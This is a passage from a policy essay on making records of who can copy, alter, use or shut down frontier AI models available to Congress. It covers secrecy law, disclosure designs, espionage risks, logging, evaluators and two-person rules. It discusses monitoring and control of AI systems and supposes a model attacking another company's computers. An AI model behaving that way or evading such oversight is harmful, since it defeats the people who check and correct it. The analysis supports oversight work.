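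| Grant access to others | Probably, because administrators could let themselves in |
| Shut the model down | No |

If an agency copied the order's definition into an AI rule, the rule would not cover a person who can switch off a system during a military operation.

The agency would also screen the people it did cover for the wrong risk. Officials deciding whether to grant a clearance are mainly predicting whether the person will give away secrets, as Justice Blackmun described in *Egan*. An engineer who can rewrite a model's instructions might be discreet and still use the model to help a friend in politics.

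When a mistake could be catastrophic, the military checks separately whether people can keep secrets and whether they can handle their work safely. People who work with nuclear weapons need a clearance, but they must also pass the Pentagon's Personnel Reliability Program, in which supervisors and doctors keep checking whether they are fit for the job. A second qualified person must be present whenever anyone could tamper with a weapon. A company could apply the same two-person rule to copying weights or changing a model's instructions, and this would probably do more good than requiring a clearance.

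The clearance system also sometimes fails to protect secrets. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recounts the case of Jack Teixeira, whom the FBI arrested in 2023 after secret documents about the war in Ukraine appeared in Discord chat rooms. Teixeira had a top secret clearance and maintained computer systems for the Air National Guard in Massachusetts. His job required him to work on the network but not to read what was on it, yet he was able to read it. Storage engineers and administrators at an AI laboratory are in much the same position.

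### Taking access away

An agency can quickly cancel a person's clearance, but the person still remembers the secrets. The agency then has to rely on the nondisclosure agreement they signed and the threat of prosecution.

When people only use a model on a company's servers, the company can end their access by closing their accounts, although they keep any answers they have saved. Anthropic showed how quickly this can happen when it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone after the June directive. A company could act just as easily on a last-minute change of mind about a safety researcher's access.

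If someone has copied the weights, however, closing their account doesn't remove the copy. Zhang and Henderson make the same point in *AI “Born Secret”?* about weights that developers publish, which nobody can take back. Weights are most like secrets in this respect, and the order contains a sensible rule for such cases. An agency that has officially released a secret can reclassify it only if, among other conditions, it can reasonably recover the information. Officials could apply the same reasoning to AI and choose not to restrict weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

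Copying also affects how long a record should last. In the invented laboratory, a safety researcher who loses her login on 1 October can do nothing to the model the next day, but a storage engineer who leaves on 1 October might have a copy at home. The company could drop the researcher from its current list and keep her dates for later investigations. It should keep listing the engineer as someone who could once copy the weights, at least until the model is too old to matter. The laboratory's table shows only when people gained their powers, so it would need another column for when they lost them.

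### Whether the names are secret

Whether a particular person has a clearance is not usually classified. Job advertisements ask for clearances, and applicants mention them. The identities of undercover intelligence officers are an exception, and the government has good reasons to protect some other people's identities.

The White House order also requires agencies to identify by name or position each official they authorize to classify information. Agencies must make this information available to the Information Security Oversight Office, a small body inside the National Archives. Classified documents must also show who classified them, by name and position or by a personal identifier. The executive branch therefore already keeps records of who controls access to secrets, in roughly the form a legislature might want for AI. But the Office reports to the President on how agencies follow the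 order, and the order does not require it to send the names to Congress.

Congress receives annual statistics on security clearances that do not identify the people involved. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) compiles them in a report required by a section of *Title 50 War and National Defense*, the part of federal law that covers intelligence. ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2018 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* lists what the report must contain, including the number of government employees and contractors who hold clearances and how long intelligence agencies take to decide on them. The statute also sorts unfinished investigations into five groups by how long they have been waiting, from 180 days or less to two years or more. If a decision takes more than a year, ODNI has to explain the delay.

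*Eligibility for Federal Gov’t Security Clearances Fell 6% in FY 2015* (Edwards 2016) gives ODNI's total of people eligible for clearances as 4,249,053 in October 2015, down from 4,514,576 a year earlier. The total was again about 4.2 million in October 2019, and ODNI seems to have published no newer figures. ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* separates people who currently have access to classified information ("in access") from those who are eligible but do not have access. Grassley and Banks did not make this distinction in their April letter.

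The list of people admitted to a single special access programme is a better precedent than these reports. The Pentagon keeps that list but does not have to send it to Congress, which favours the administration, although it shows only what Congress has so far chosen to require. An administration might also cite the reports, since Congress has long accepted totals for people with access to secrets. But a list of four million names would be useless to a committee, and most of those people have seen only a few secrets. The invented laboratory has 48 people on its record, few enough for a senator to read every name.

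The administration's best argument for secrecy is that a list can reveal more than its separate entries do. The order lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal a connection that itself qualifies for classification. For example, it may not be sensitive that an engineer named Smith works for an AI company, or that an agency in Maryland uses the company's model. A list showing that Smith flies to Maryland each month to service a version used to plan cyberattacks is more sensitive.

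This argument is much stronger for an agency's record than for a staff list that belongs to a company. But if the company had to file that list with the Commerce Department, the Department would hold a copy and might claim the power to classify it. Filing the list with an officer of Congress instead would not give the Department that opportunity.

The order forbids classifying information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, so an agency couldn't properly use it to cover up a political adviser's login. But only people already allowed to see the information can challenge its classification, and their appeals go to a panel whose six members all represent parts of the executive branch. A committee that suspected a cover-up would find a statute requiring the agency to name the person with access more useful.

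### Members of Congress as readers

Members of Congress do not need a security clearance to receive classified information, because by long practice their office makes them eligible. They can attend briefings without a background check on their debts, foreign contacts or drug use. House members swear an oath not to disclose classified information improperly, and their staff need clearances in the ordinary way.

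If the list of people with privileged access to a model is like a classified document, senators may already be able to read it. Classifying the list would give an administration a reason to keep it from newspapers, but the administration would need another reason to keep it from Congress, such as the President's claimed authority over all disclosures of classified information.

The agency might say that a particular senator does not need to know. The order leaves that decision to officials "within the executive branch". A senator on the Agriculture Committee might have trouble explaining why she needs the names of NSA analysts who test AI models. A senator on the Intelligence Committee would find it easier, but the agency would still be deciding what its own overseer needs to know.

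Congress could deal with most of this by naming in statute the committees that will receive the record, which would establish that their work requires it. A President might still object to a particular disclosure, but could hardly argue that the committee didn't need the names.

### Private information that the government can make secret

Two statutes let the government impose secrecy on information that private people created. The Atomic Energy Act, the more drastic of the two, covers data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, and on producing the materials for them or using those materials to generate energy. Such data is "Restricted Data" from the moment anyone thinks of it, unless the government has released it. Zhang and Henderson describe how the government classified the work of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper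 in 1976 from public sources.

The best test of the Act came three years later. The writer Howard Morland had interviewed scientists and government employees and written an account of how a hydrogen bomb works, which *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to publish. The government sued, arguing in *United States v. Progressive* that although much of the information was public, the danger came from combining ideas that nobody had published together. With some reluctance, Judge Robert Warren blocked publication because wrongly allowing it might help start a nuclear war. Another newspaper then printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule.

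One district judge's decision does not bind other courts, so nobody knows whether the Supreme Court would accept this kind of secrecy. The Act still counts against the President's side of the comparison, because Congress passed a statute when the government wanted to control nuclear information regardless of who had produced it. The original 1946 version also created a joint committee of both chambers and required the new Atomic Energy Commission to keep that committee "fully and currently informed".

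The Act would cover an AI model today only if the model contained nuclear secrets. Zhang and Henderson think the weights of an openly published model might be Restricted Data if users could get weapons information out of them. If a company runs the model on its own servers and can filter the answers, perhaps only an answer that reveals the information would be Restricted Data. This distinction makes sense for the public, which never sees the closed model's weights. It works less well for the 20 people in the invented laboratory who can copy the weights, because they could run the model without the filter.

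If a laboratory's weights counted as Restricted Data, the government would have to investigate and approve those 20 people before they could keep working with the files. Any foreign nationals among them would probably lose their access. The government would have a list of names, but Congress might still get only totals. The Act would not cover a model that was merely very good at hacking, which was the main worry about Mythos.

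A company might also struggle to tell whether it was breaking the law, because it can't check its model's answers against information it isn't allowed to see. Zhang and Henderson say that a few large companies may be able to settle this privately with officials, but that smaller ones need clear thresholds and a process for testing. They also doubt that secrecy is the right tool. If ordinary people can use models that reconstruct nuclear secrets, they argue, the government should perhaps concentrate on later steps, which for a bomb presumably include getting the plutonium.

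Mark and Scher are more favourable to new secrecy laws. They treat the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research, meaning the methods researchers discover more than the models companies build with them. They call the policy sound but say they are not specifically recommending it as a priority. They think no agency now has the power to classify such research, so Congress would have to grant it.

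Mark and Scher's analysis of free speech suggests that a law about weights would be easier to defend than a law about research. Courts would probably treat weights as instructions to a machine, because people do not communicate with each other in billions of numbers. A research paper is plainly speech, so to stop someone publishing one, the government would have to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, the standard the Supreme Court used when it let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that AI had not yet shown such destructive power. After the break-ins of 2026, the government would have more evidence to show a judge, but not of a danger close to that of a hydrogen bomb.

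The other statute, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, applies once somebody seeks a patent. If the government thinks that publishing the invention would harm national security, it can withhold the patent and issue a secrecy order that forbids the inventor to describe the invention to anyone. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2016), 5,680 secrecy orders were in force at the end of fiscal year 2016. The patent office had issued 121 new orders that year and withdrawn 20. Most covered inventions that the government had helped to develop.

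A patent application has to explain how an invention works, but an AI company could explain a training method without including the weights, and it usually keeps both secret. To use the Act on weights, Congress would have to let the government issue an order without a patent application. An order not to disclose weights would change very little for a company that already guarded them closely, though it would matter to a developer that planned to publish them. Nobody seems to have argued publicly for using the Act in this way.

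When the patent office shows a private inventor's application to defence officials under the Invention Secrecy Act, each official who sees it must sign a dated acknowledgement, which goes into the application's file. Congress has therefore already required a record of which officials saw a private party's sensitive technology and when. A similar rule for officials who test companies' unreleased models would have a precedent.

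### Three hard cases

Companies and agencies increasingly work on the same systems, so the line between private models and government secrets is not always clear. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) will make this overlap more common. In it, President Trump tells the military and intelligence agencies to get the most advanced models quickly, and lets them customise commercial models or build their own.

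**A private model on a classified network.** Installing a company's commercial model on a classified Pentagon network does not by itself make the model's weights classified. Officers' prompts, the model's answers and any standing instructions that describe a mission may be. The Pentagon could say that its copy of the weights is now under government control, but it would still have to explain what damage would follow from disclosing weights that the company also uses to serve ordinary customers. It would have a better case if the company had never released the model. Even then, classifying the Pentagon's copy would not automatically make the company's original a government secret.

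Each side should therefore record its own people, because the company knows who can copy or change the original and the Pentagon knows who can use the model on its network. The memorandum also moves some powers from the company's list to the Pentagon's. Agencies must make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable a system the armed forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A company's record might then list nobody who can shut down the military version, even though several officers could. If a company repeatedly defies this policy, agencies must end its contracts, with exceptions of up to a year. They report those exceptions to two of the President's advisers, but the memorandum does not require them to tell Congress.

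If an agency fine-tunes a model on classified documents, the new weights are probably classified too. Under the order, information stays classified when someone restates it or generates it "in new form", and models can sometimes repeat passages from their training data. If the agency used only unclassified material, the government still produced the new weights, so an official could classify them, but would have to decide to do so and give a reason.

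Neither possibility affects the company's original model. Engineers often store the changes from fine-tuning in a small separate file, which the agency could classify on its own. The agency would have to record who has access to the fine-tuned version, since the company may not know that it exists. The record would also have to go with the model to any other agency that received it. The White House memorandum gives officials 120 days to start exchanges through which agencies can share models across several secure networks.

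A training engineer at the hypothetical laboratory might also hold a security clearance and spend two days a week on an agency's version of the model. Both records should list the engineer, each with the powers that apply to that system. If the agency withdrew the clearance, the engineer would have to stop the government work. The President's authority over clearances would not extend to the engineer's login at the laboratory, so the laboratory could leave it active, though it would probably want to know why the clearance was withdrawn.

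Under the memorandum, agencies can also help willing companies vet their staff. If the FBI checked the engineer's background and found nothing, the laboratory would still be the one granting access to its weights. Otherwise the President could gain authority over a company's staff by offering to vet them.

The most valuable fact for a legislator is that the same engineer is on both lists, because someone who can alter the commercial model and install the agency's next version could carry a hidden change from one to the other. It is also the fact the government has the best reason to classify, because it connects a named person to secret work. The laboratory's filing could leave out the government work, and the agency could tell the committees about the overlap in a classified annex.

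## What to disclose, to whom, and with what protection

Congress could ask the invented laboratory for anything from two numbers to 48 names. It would also have to decide how often to ask, who should receive the answer, and how to punish anyone who falsifies or leaks it. Each choice affects the others. For example, the laboratory can safely disclose more if only four legislators will read the list than if any newspaper can print it.

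### Four choices

The laboratory would reveal least by reporting only totals, such as 46 people with privileged access and two others who control access without having it. If the chief executive, one of those two, took a login to the unrestricted model in the same week that a safety researcher gave one up, the first total would stay at 46 and the second would fall to one. That would look like an improvement. A report by role would reveal the chief executive's login, and O'Keefe's "authorized users" could also be a list of roles. Only names, or a permanent code for each person, would show that one engineer held two roles.

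The second choice is when to disclose. A regular report should include every change since the previous one, so that short-lived logins appear in it. Notices within a few days of each change would reach the reader sooner, but most would concern routine staff moves. Inspection on request is the least burdensome, but the inspector has to know when to ask, and asking warns the company.

Companies could disclose this information to an agency, an auditor, a legislative committee or the public. An agency answers to the President, an auditor is usually paid by the company it audits, and a committee may leak or divide along party lines. Nobody can pressure the whole public into ignoring a worrying disclosure, but publishing the information would also give it to foreign intelligence services.

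Congress would need few new penalties for false entries. Knowingly and wilfully lying in a document that a statute requires someone to file with Congress is already a federal crime, punishable by up to five years in prison. Making the right person responsible is harder, because the lawyer who signs the form may not know that an executive has a secret login. Congress could require the chief executive to certify the record personally, as chief executives of listed companies have had to do with financial reports since 2002. It should also let companies correct honest mistakes without punishment, since a list that changes often will contain some errors.

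### Three versions of the record

Congress might consider three designs for the laboratory's record.

- The laboratory publishes everyone's name, role and powers each quarter.
- It sends the same list to a committee in confidence each quarter, and reports each change within seven days.
- It keeps the list itself. An auditor checks it twice a year and sends the committee totals and a description of any anomalies.

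AI companies do not seem to publish how often their permissions change, so the following rates are assumptions. Each month, the laboratory replaces 2% of the people on the list, and another 4% gain or lose a power. The exception is the cloud company's technician, whom that company replaces every month.

In a quarter, about three of the other 47 people would leave (47 × 0.02 × 3 = 2.8), three would arrive, and between five and six would have their powers changed (47 × 0.04 × 3 = 5.6). Turnover in the technician's job would add three departures and three arrivals, for a total of about 17 changes.

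Some of those changes affect the same line of the list. The chance that a line is still correct after *t* months is 0.94^*t*, which is 83% after three months. About eight of the 47 lines would be wrong by then, and adding the technician makes it nine of 48. Four of the nine would name someone who no longer had access, and the four replacements would be missing.

| Version | Who can read the names | How far behind it falls |
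|---|---|---|
| Public list | Anyone | Nine of 48 lines are wrong just before the next issue |
| Committee's list, with notices | A few legislators and their staff | About one change behind at any time |
| Company's list, with an auditor | The company and the auditor | Before each new check, 16 of 48 lines differ from those the auditor last saw |

The actual rates could easily be higher than assumed. Wilkins describes in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* how Meta tried to hire OpenAI's developers in 2025 with signing bonuses reportedly as high as nine figures. At about the same time, OpenAI was cutting the number of employees who could see sensitive information. If events like these doubled the rates, 16 lines of the public list would be wrong after three months.

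The public list is the worst of the three designs. Its errors would make it unreliable evidence of who could alter the model on a given day, but its 39 correct entries would still be useful to a foreign spy.

The auditor's version is the safest for the engineers, but the committee would learn almost nothing from its totals. The laboratory's list would have 48 people at the start of the quarter and 48 at the end, despite 17 changes. The committee would depend on the anomalies, so Congress should define them in the law. They might include a working login that belongs to someone who has left, a person who can approve their own requests, and an executive who gains any of the six powers. Without a definition, an auditor who wanted to keep the company's business could treat an unusual grant as routine. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that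 Accenture, which Anthropic chose as its first embedded evaluator, already runs a joint business group with the company.

Of the three lists, only the committee's would let legislators identify a suspect without help from the company or someone it pays. But the committee does not need every name in advance to do that. The laboratory could name its chief executive and head of security, who control access, and identify its 44 engineers, researchers and other technical staff by code. The two government testers would appear under their agency, with their names in a classified annex if necessary. An outside body that the company does not pay, such as a court, would hold the key to the codes.

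Under this combined design, the committee would hear within a week if the chief executive got a login. If engineer 17 gained unrestricted use of the model, the committee could ask who engineer 17 was. The law should state explicitly that either the chair or the most senior minority member can ask, because the FRONTIER Act's redaction rules leave doubt about who sees what.

### Harms to the people named

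Foreign recruiters already look for people with special access. In June 2026, the FBI and the domestic intelligence agencies of Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand warned about Chinese military intelligence officers on LinkedIn and job sites. According to Bloomberg's *US, ‘Five Eyes’ Allies Warn of LinkedIn China Spying Threat* (2026), the officers targeted government staff and "anyone with access to classified or privileged information".

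The following week the Justice Department announced the seizure of 13 websites, most of them posing as consulting firms. Suspected Chinese agents had used them to advertise vague jobs, pay well for reports and press applicants for "insider" information. They targeted people with security clearances or sensitive government information, and the Department did not mention AI engineers. But these recruiters had to advertise and wait for useful people to apply, whereas someone with the laboratory's list would know whom to approach.

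AI companies take the threat of espionage seriously. NDTV Profit's *Sex, Bribes And Spies* describes OpenAI training sessions that warn staff about seduction and about a stranger at a playground who chats about children before bringing up the employee's job. Prosecutors have charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a former OpenAI employee, with trying to record conversations in an executive conference room. They have not accused him of stealing trade secrets or working for a foreign government, so the case is not evidence of recruitment. No public case seems to show a spy blackmailing an AI engineer.

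According to NDTV's *Sex, Spies and Silicon Valley*, Jacob Coxon, who used to work at OpenAI and Anthropic, is 90% certain that spies have already infiltrated the big AI companies. This is one person's opinion, but if he is right, a foreign government might learn little from a leaked list of who controls privileged access.

There is more evidence of physical danger. The Wall Street Journal's *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* describes an attempt to firebomb Sam Altman's house in April 2026. Five days later, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that one of the company's executives was going to be killed. In June, Anthropic reported a customer who had threatened to bring a pistol to its office over a refund. Liferaft, a threat-monitoring company, found that online threats against AI chiefs and data centres grew sevenfold between late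 February and May, then fell somewhat in June.

Most of these people targeted a famous executive or a building. A public list would give them the names of ordinary engineers, who have no bodyguards. World Journal's *頂尖AI公司防間諜 要求員工別做「這些事」* reports that Anthropic spent $2.7 million on personal security for staff, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The company has also banned nearly all clothing and other goods with its logo and tells staff to hide their badges when they leave the office. Publishing employees' names would largely defeat those precautions.

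The risk of poaching is a weaker reason for secrecy. Rivals already find the people they want to hire, as Meta did, and the engineers with the widest permissions don't necessarily have the best ideas.

### Protecting the names

The committee could avoid much of the danger with ordinary precautions. It does not need home addresses or photographs. It could keep the list on paper in a secure room, log each reader, and give readers copies with slightly different wording so that investigators could trace a leak. The law could also require the committee to tell the laboratory about a leak immediately, so that the laboratory could move the most dangerous permissions to other people. Engineers on the leaked list would be less attractive targets once they could no longer copy the weights.

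The Intelligence Identities Protection Act of 1982 is the obvious comparison for penalties. Congress passed it after a small group of Americans, some of them former intelligence employees, set out to expose covert agents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Identities Protection Act*. The current text, in the United States Code's *Protection of Certain National Security Information* (2024), provides up to 15 years in prison for someone who had authorised access to classified information identifying an agent and intentionally disclosed it. The maximum is ten years if the person learned the identity only as a result of other classified access. An outsider can get up to three years for a pattern of activities intended to expose agents. In each case, the person must know that the government is trying to hide its connection to the agent.

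The Act would not protect a storage engineer at a private laboratory, because his job is not secret and he does not work for an intelligence agency. It might protect an NSA analyst who tests AI models, if her employment there is classified. Before Congress changed the definition in 2019, she would also have had to be serving abroad or to have served there within the previous five years.

Prosecutors have seldom used the Intelligence Identities Protection Act. Lawfare's *Congress Should Think Twice Before Expanding the Intelligence Identities Protection Act* describes the cases of John Kiriakou, who disclosed an agent's identity to a journalist, and Sharon Scranage, a CIA clerk who disclosed identities to Ghanaian intelligence.

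Congress could reasonably copy the penalties for insiders, making it a crime for a committee aide or auditor to deliberately leak an engineer's name learned from the record. It should not copy the offence for outsiders, because many engineers list their employer on LinkedIn, and a reporter who identifies one from a public profile exposes nothing the government was hiding.

Congress kept its own right to receive the government's most sensitive names even in the Act that protects them. Sending an agent's identity to either intelligence committee is not an offence under the Act, and the executive cannot use the Act as authority to withhold information from Congress. But a senator who read the names aloud in the chamber would face no criminal penalty, so limiting how many people see the names would probably protect them better than longer prison sentences would.

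### Logs and automatic warnings

Some people would rather monitor how officials use AI than list who can use it. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* recommends comprehensive logs of government AI use, which would count as federal records so that officials could not simply delete them. Software would flag suspicious behaviour by AI systems and alert an oversight body, such as a congressional committee or something like the court that approves national security surveillance. AI companies often cannot do this monitoring now because government contracts forbid them to keep the data.

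Such logs would show what officials did with a model through its normal channels better than an access record would. But if an engineer copies the weights and runs the model at home, the government's log won't record that use, and someone who can switch the logging off can also avoid being recorded. The access record would identify both people, and it should also include anyone who can change the rules for flagging.

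Committees would also struggle with the volume of flagged requests, which would be much harder to read through than a list of 48 people. If an agency's staff sent a model 100,000 requests a day and the software wrongly flagged one in a thousand, the committee would receive 100 false alarms every day. It would need technical staff or further AI systems to sort them, and somebody would have to check those systems.

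### Whistleblowers and embedded evaluators

Employees may know things that are never logged, such as an executive's spoken order to an engineer. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill, would protect employees who report AI security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond to serious dangers. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* explains that a whistleblower would need only a reasonable belief that the problem existed. If the Department of Labor did not decide a retaliation complaint within 180 days, the employee could go to federal court. A hostile administration therefore could not delay the case forever, though it could still issue a hasty decision against the employee before the deadline.

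Whistleblowing depends on someone being brave enough to speak. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Mikita Balesni, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, as saying that former colleagues are afraid the company will search their personal phones, though OpenAI disputes his account. If the law required companies to disclose access records, that information would be available even if employees were too afraid to come forward.

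The two measures would also strengthen each other. A chief executive who gets a login to an unrestricted model may not break any law now, so an employee who reported it might not be protected. If a statute required the company to record that login, leaving it out would be a violation the employee could report.

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its staff. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that in mid-October Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools. Staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.

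Evaluators like these can find out whether a company follows its own rules, which a list cannot show. A METR employee who writes for Planned Obsolescence describes an older, more limited method, in which METR sent companies written questions and lawyers and public relations staff reviewed the answers. A friend of the employee compared this to checking a building's security by asking, "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?"

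OpenAI's arrangement is more restrictive. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but they can say that OpenAI refused to confirm something. If an engineer told Apollo that an executive had a secret login, an access record might let Apollo establish this independently.

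All of this remains voluntary, and none of the agreements gives Congress a right to see what the evaluators see. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that, as recently as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, although Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. The evaluators may hold some of the six powers themselves, and if they do, the access record should include them too.

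### Requiring two people to approve

A two-person rule like the one for nuclear weapons would stop some abuses that a list of people with access could only help to investigate, such as one engineer copying the weights or one administrator granting access. The approvals would also leave a record of who agreed to each action. Forethought suggests something similar for autonomous weapons.

One of the laboratory's three administrators could get around the two-person rule by creating a second account and using it to approve their own request. The approval log would show two accounts and look proper, so only a record that links each account to a person would reveal the problem. The rule would also help little if the chief executive could order both people to agree, so at least one approver should work outside the requester's chain of command.

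Congress should exempt emergency shutdowns from any requirement for a second person's approval. An operator who sees a model attacking another company's computers at night should not have to wake a colleague before stopping it.

### One project run by government and companies

The record would need a different design if the government brought the leading companies into a single project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how to make such a project safer without arguing for or against it. The paper mostly leaves out the danger of concentrated power, but several of its proposals would affect who should hold the list.

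She wants Congress to create a civilian board of technical experts that could forbid the project to train or use a model. Its members would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as on-site contractors have. She bases the proposal partly on the board that oversees safety at nuclear weapons facilities, which has up to five members, no more than three from one party. The President nominates them and the Senate confirms them.

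Such a board could keep the full list of names and compare it with the permissions on the project's computers. A congressional committee with members from both parties should have its own copy, because the President might be able to replace the board's members. In June 2025 Trump dismissed a commissioner of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Hastings-Woodhouse also uses as a model.

The combination of codes and names would also make less sense in a single national project. With a private company, the committee can start with codes because the government and rival companies provide some check on a dishonest chief executive. In a national project, the government is a partner and there may be no serious rival, so Congress would have a much stronger reason to hold every name from the start. But a leak would also be more damaging, since foreign spies could concentrate on one group of people.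 Many of the names would probably be classified, and the Intelligence Identities Protection Act might cover some of them.

Hastings-Woodhouse would require technical teams to report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever they increased computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed certain capabilities. Congress could require an updated access list with each of these reports, because a quarterly list might be two months old when a model first developed a dangerous capability.

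Her shutdown plan would add more entries to the record. Any member of the technical staff who feared an imminent disaster could ask a designated person to halt training, and only senior people could prolong the halt. That role would rotate among senior staff, so the record would have to show who held it each day. The record would also have to include the President, who could order a halt through the designated person without having a login.

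She recommends preparing for an attempt by people inside the project to seize power, which might require an emergency shutdown or military intervention. Responders would need to know immediately which accounts to close and whose orders to ignore. The plotters could alter any access list they controlled, so responders would need a recent copy from outside the project. If the President were among the plotters, an outside copy that only the executive branch could open would be useless.
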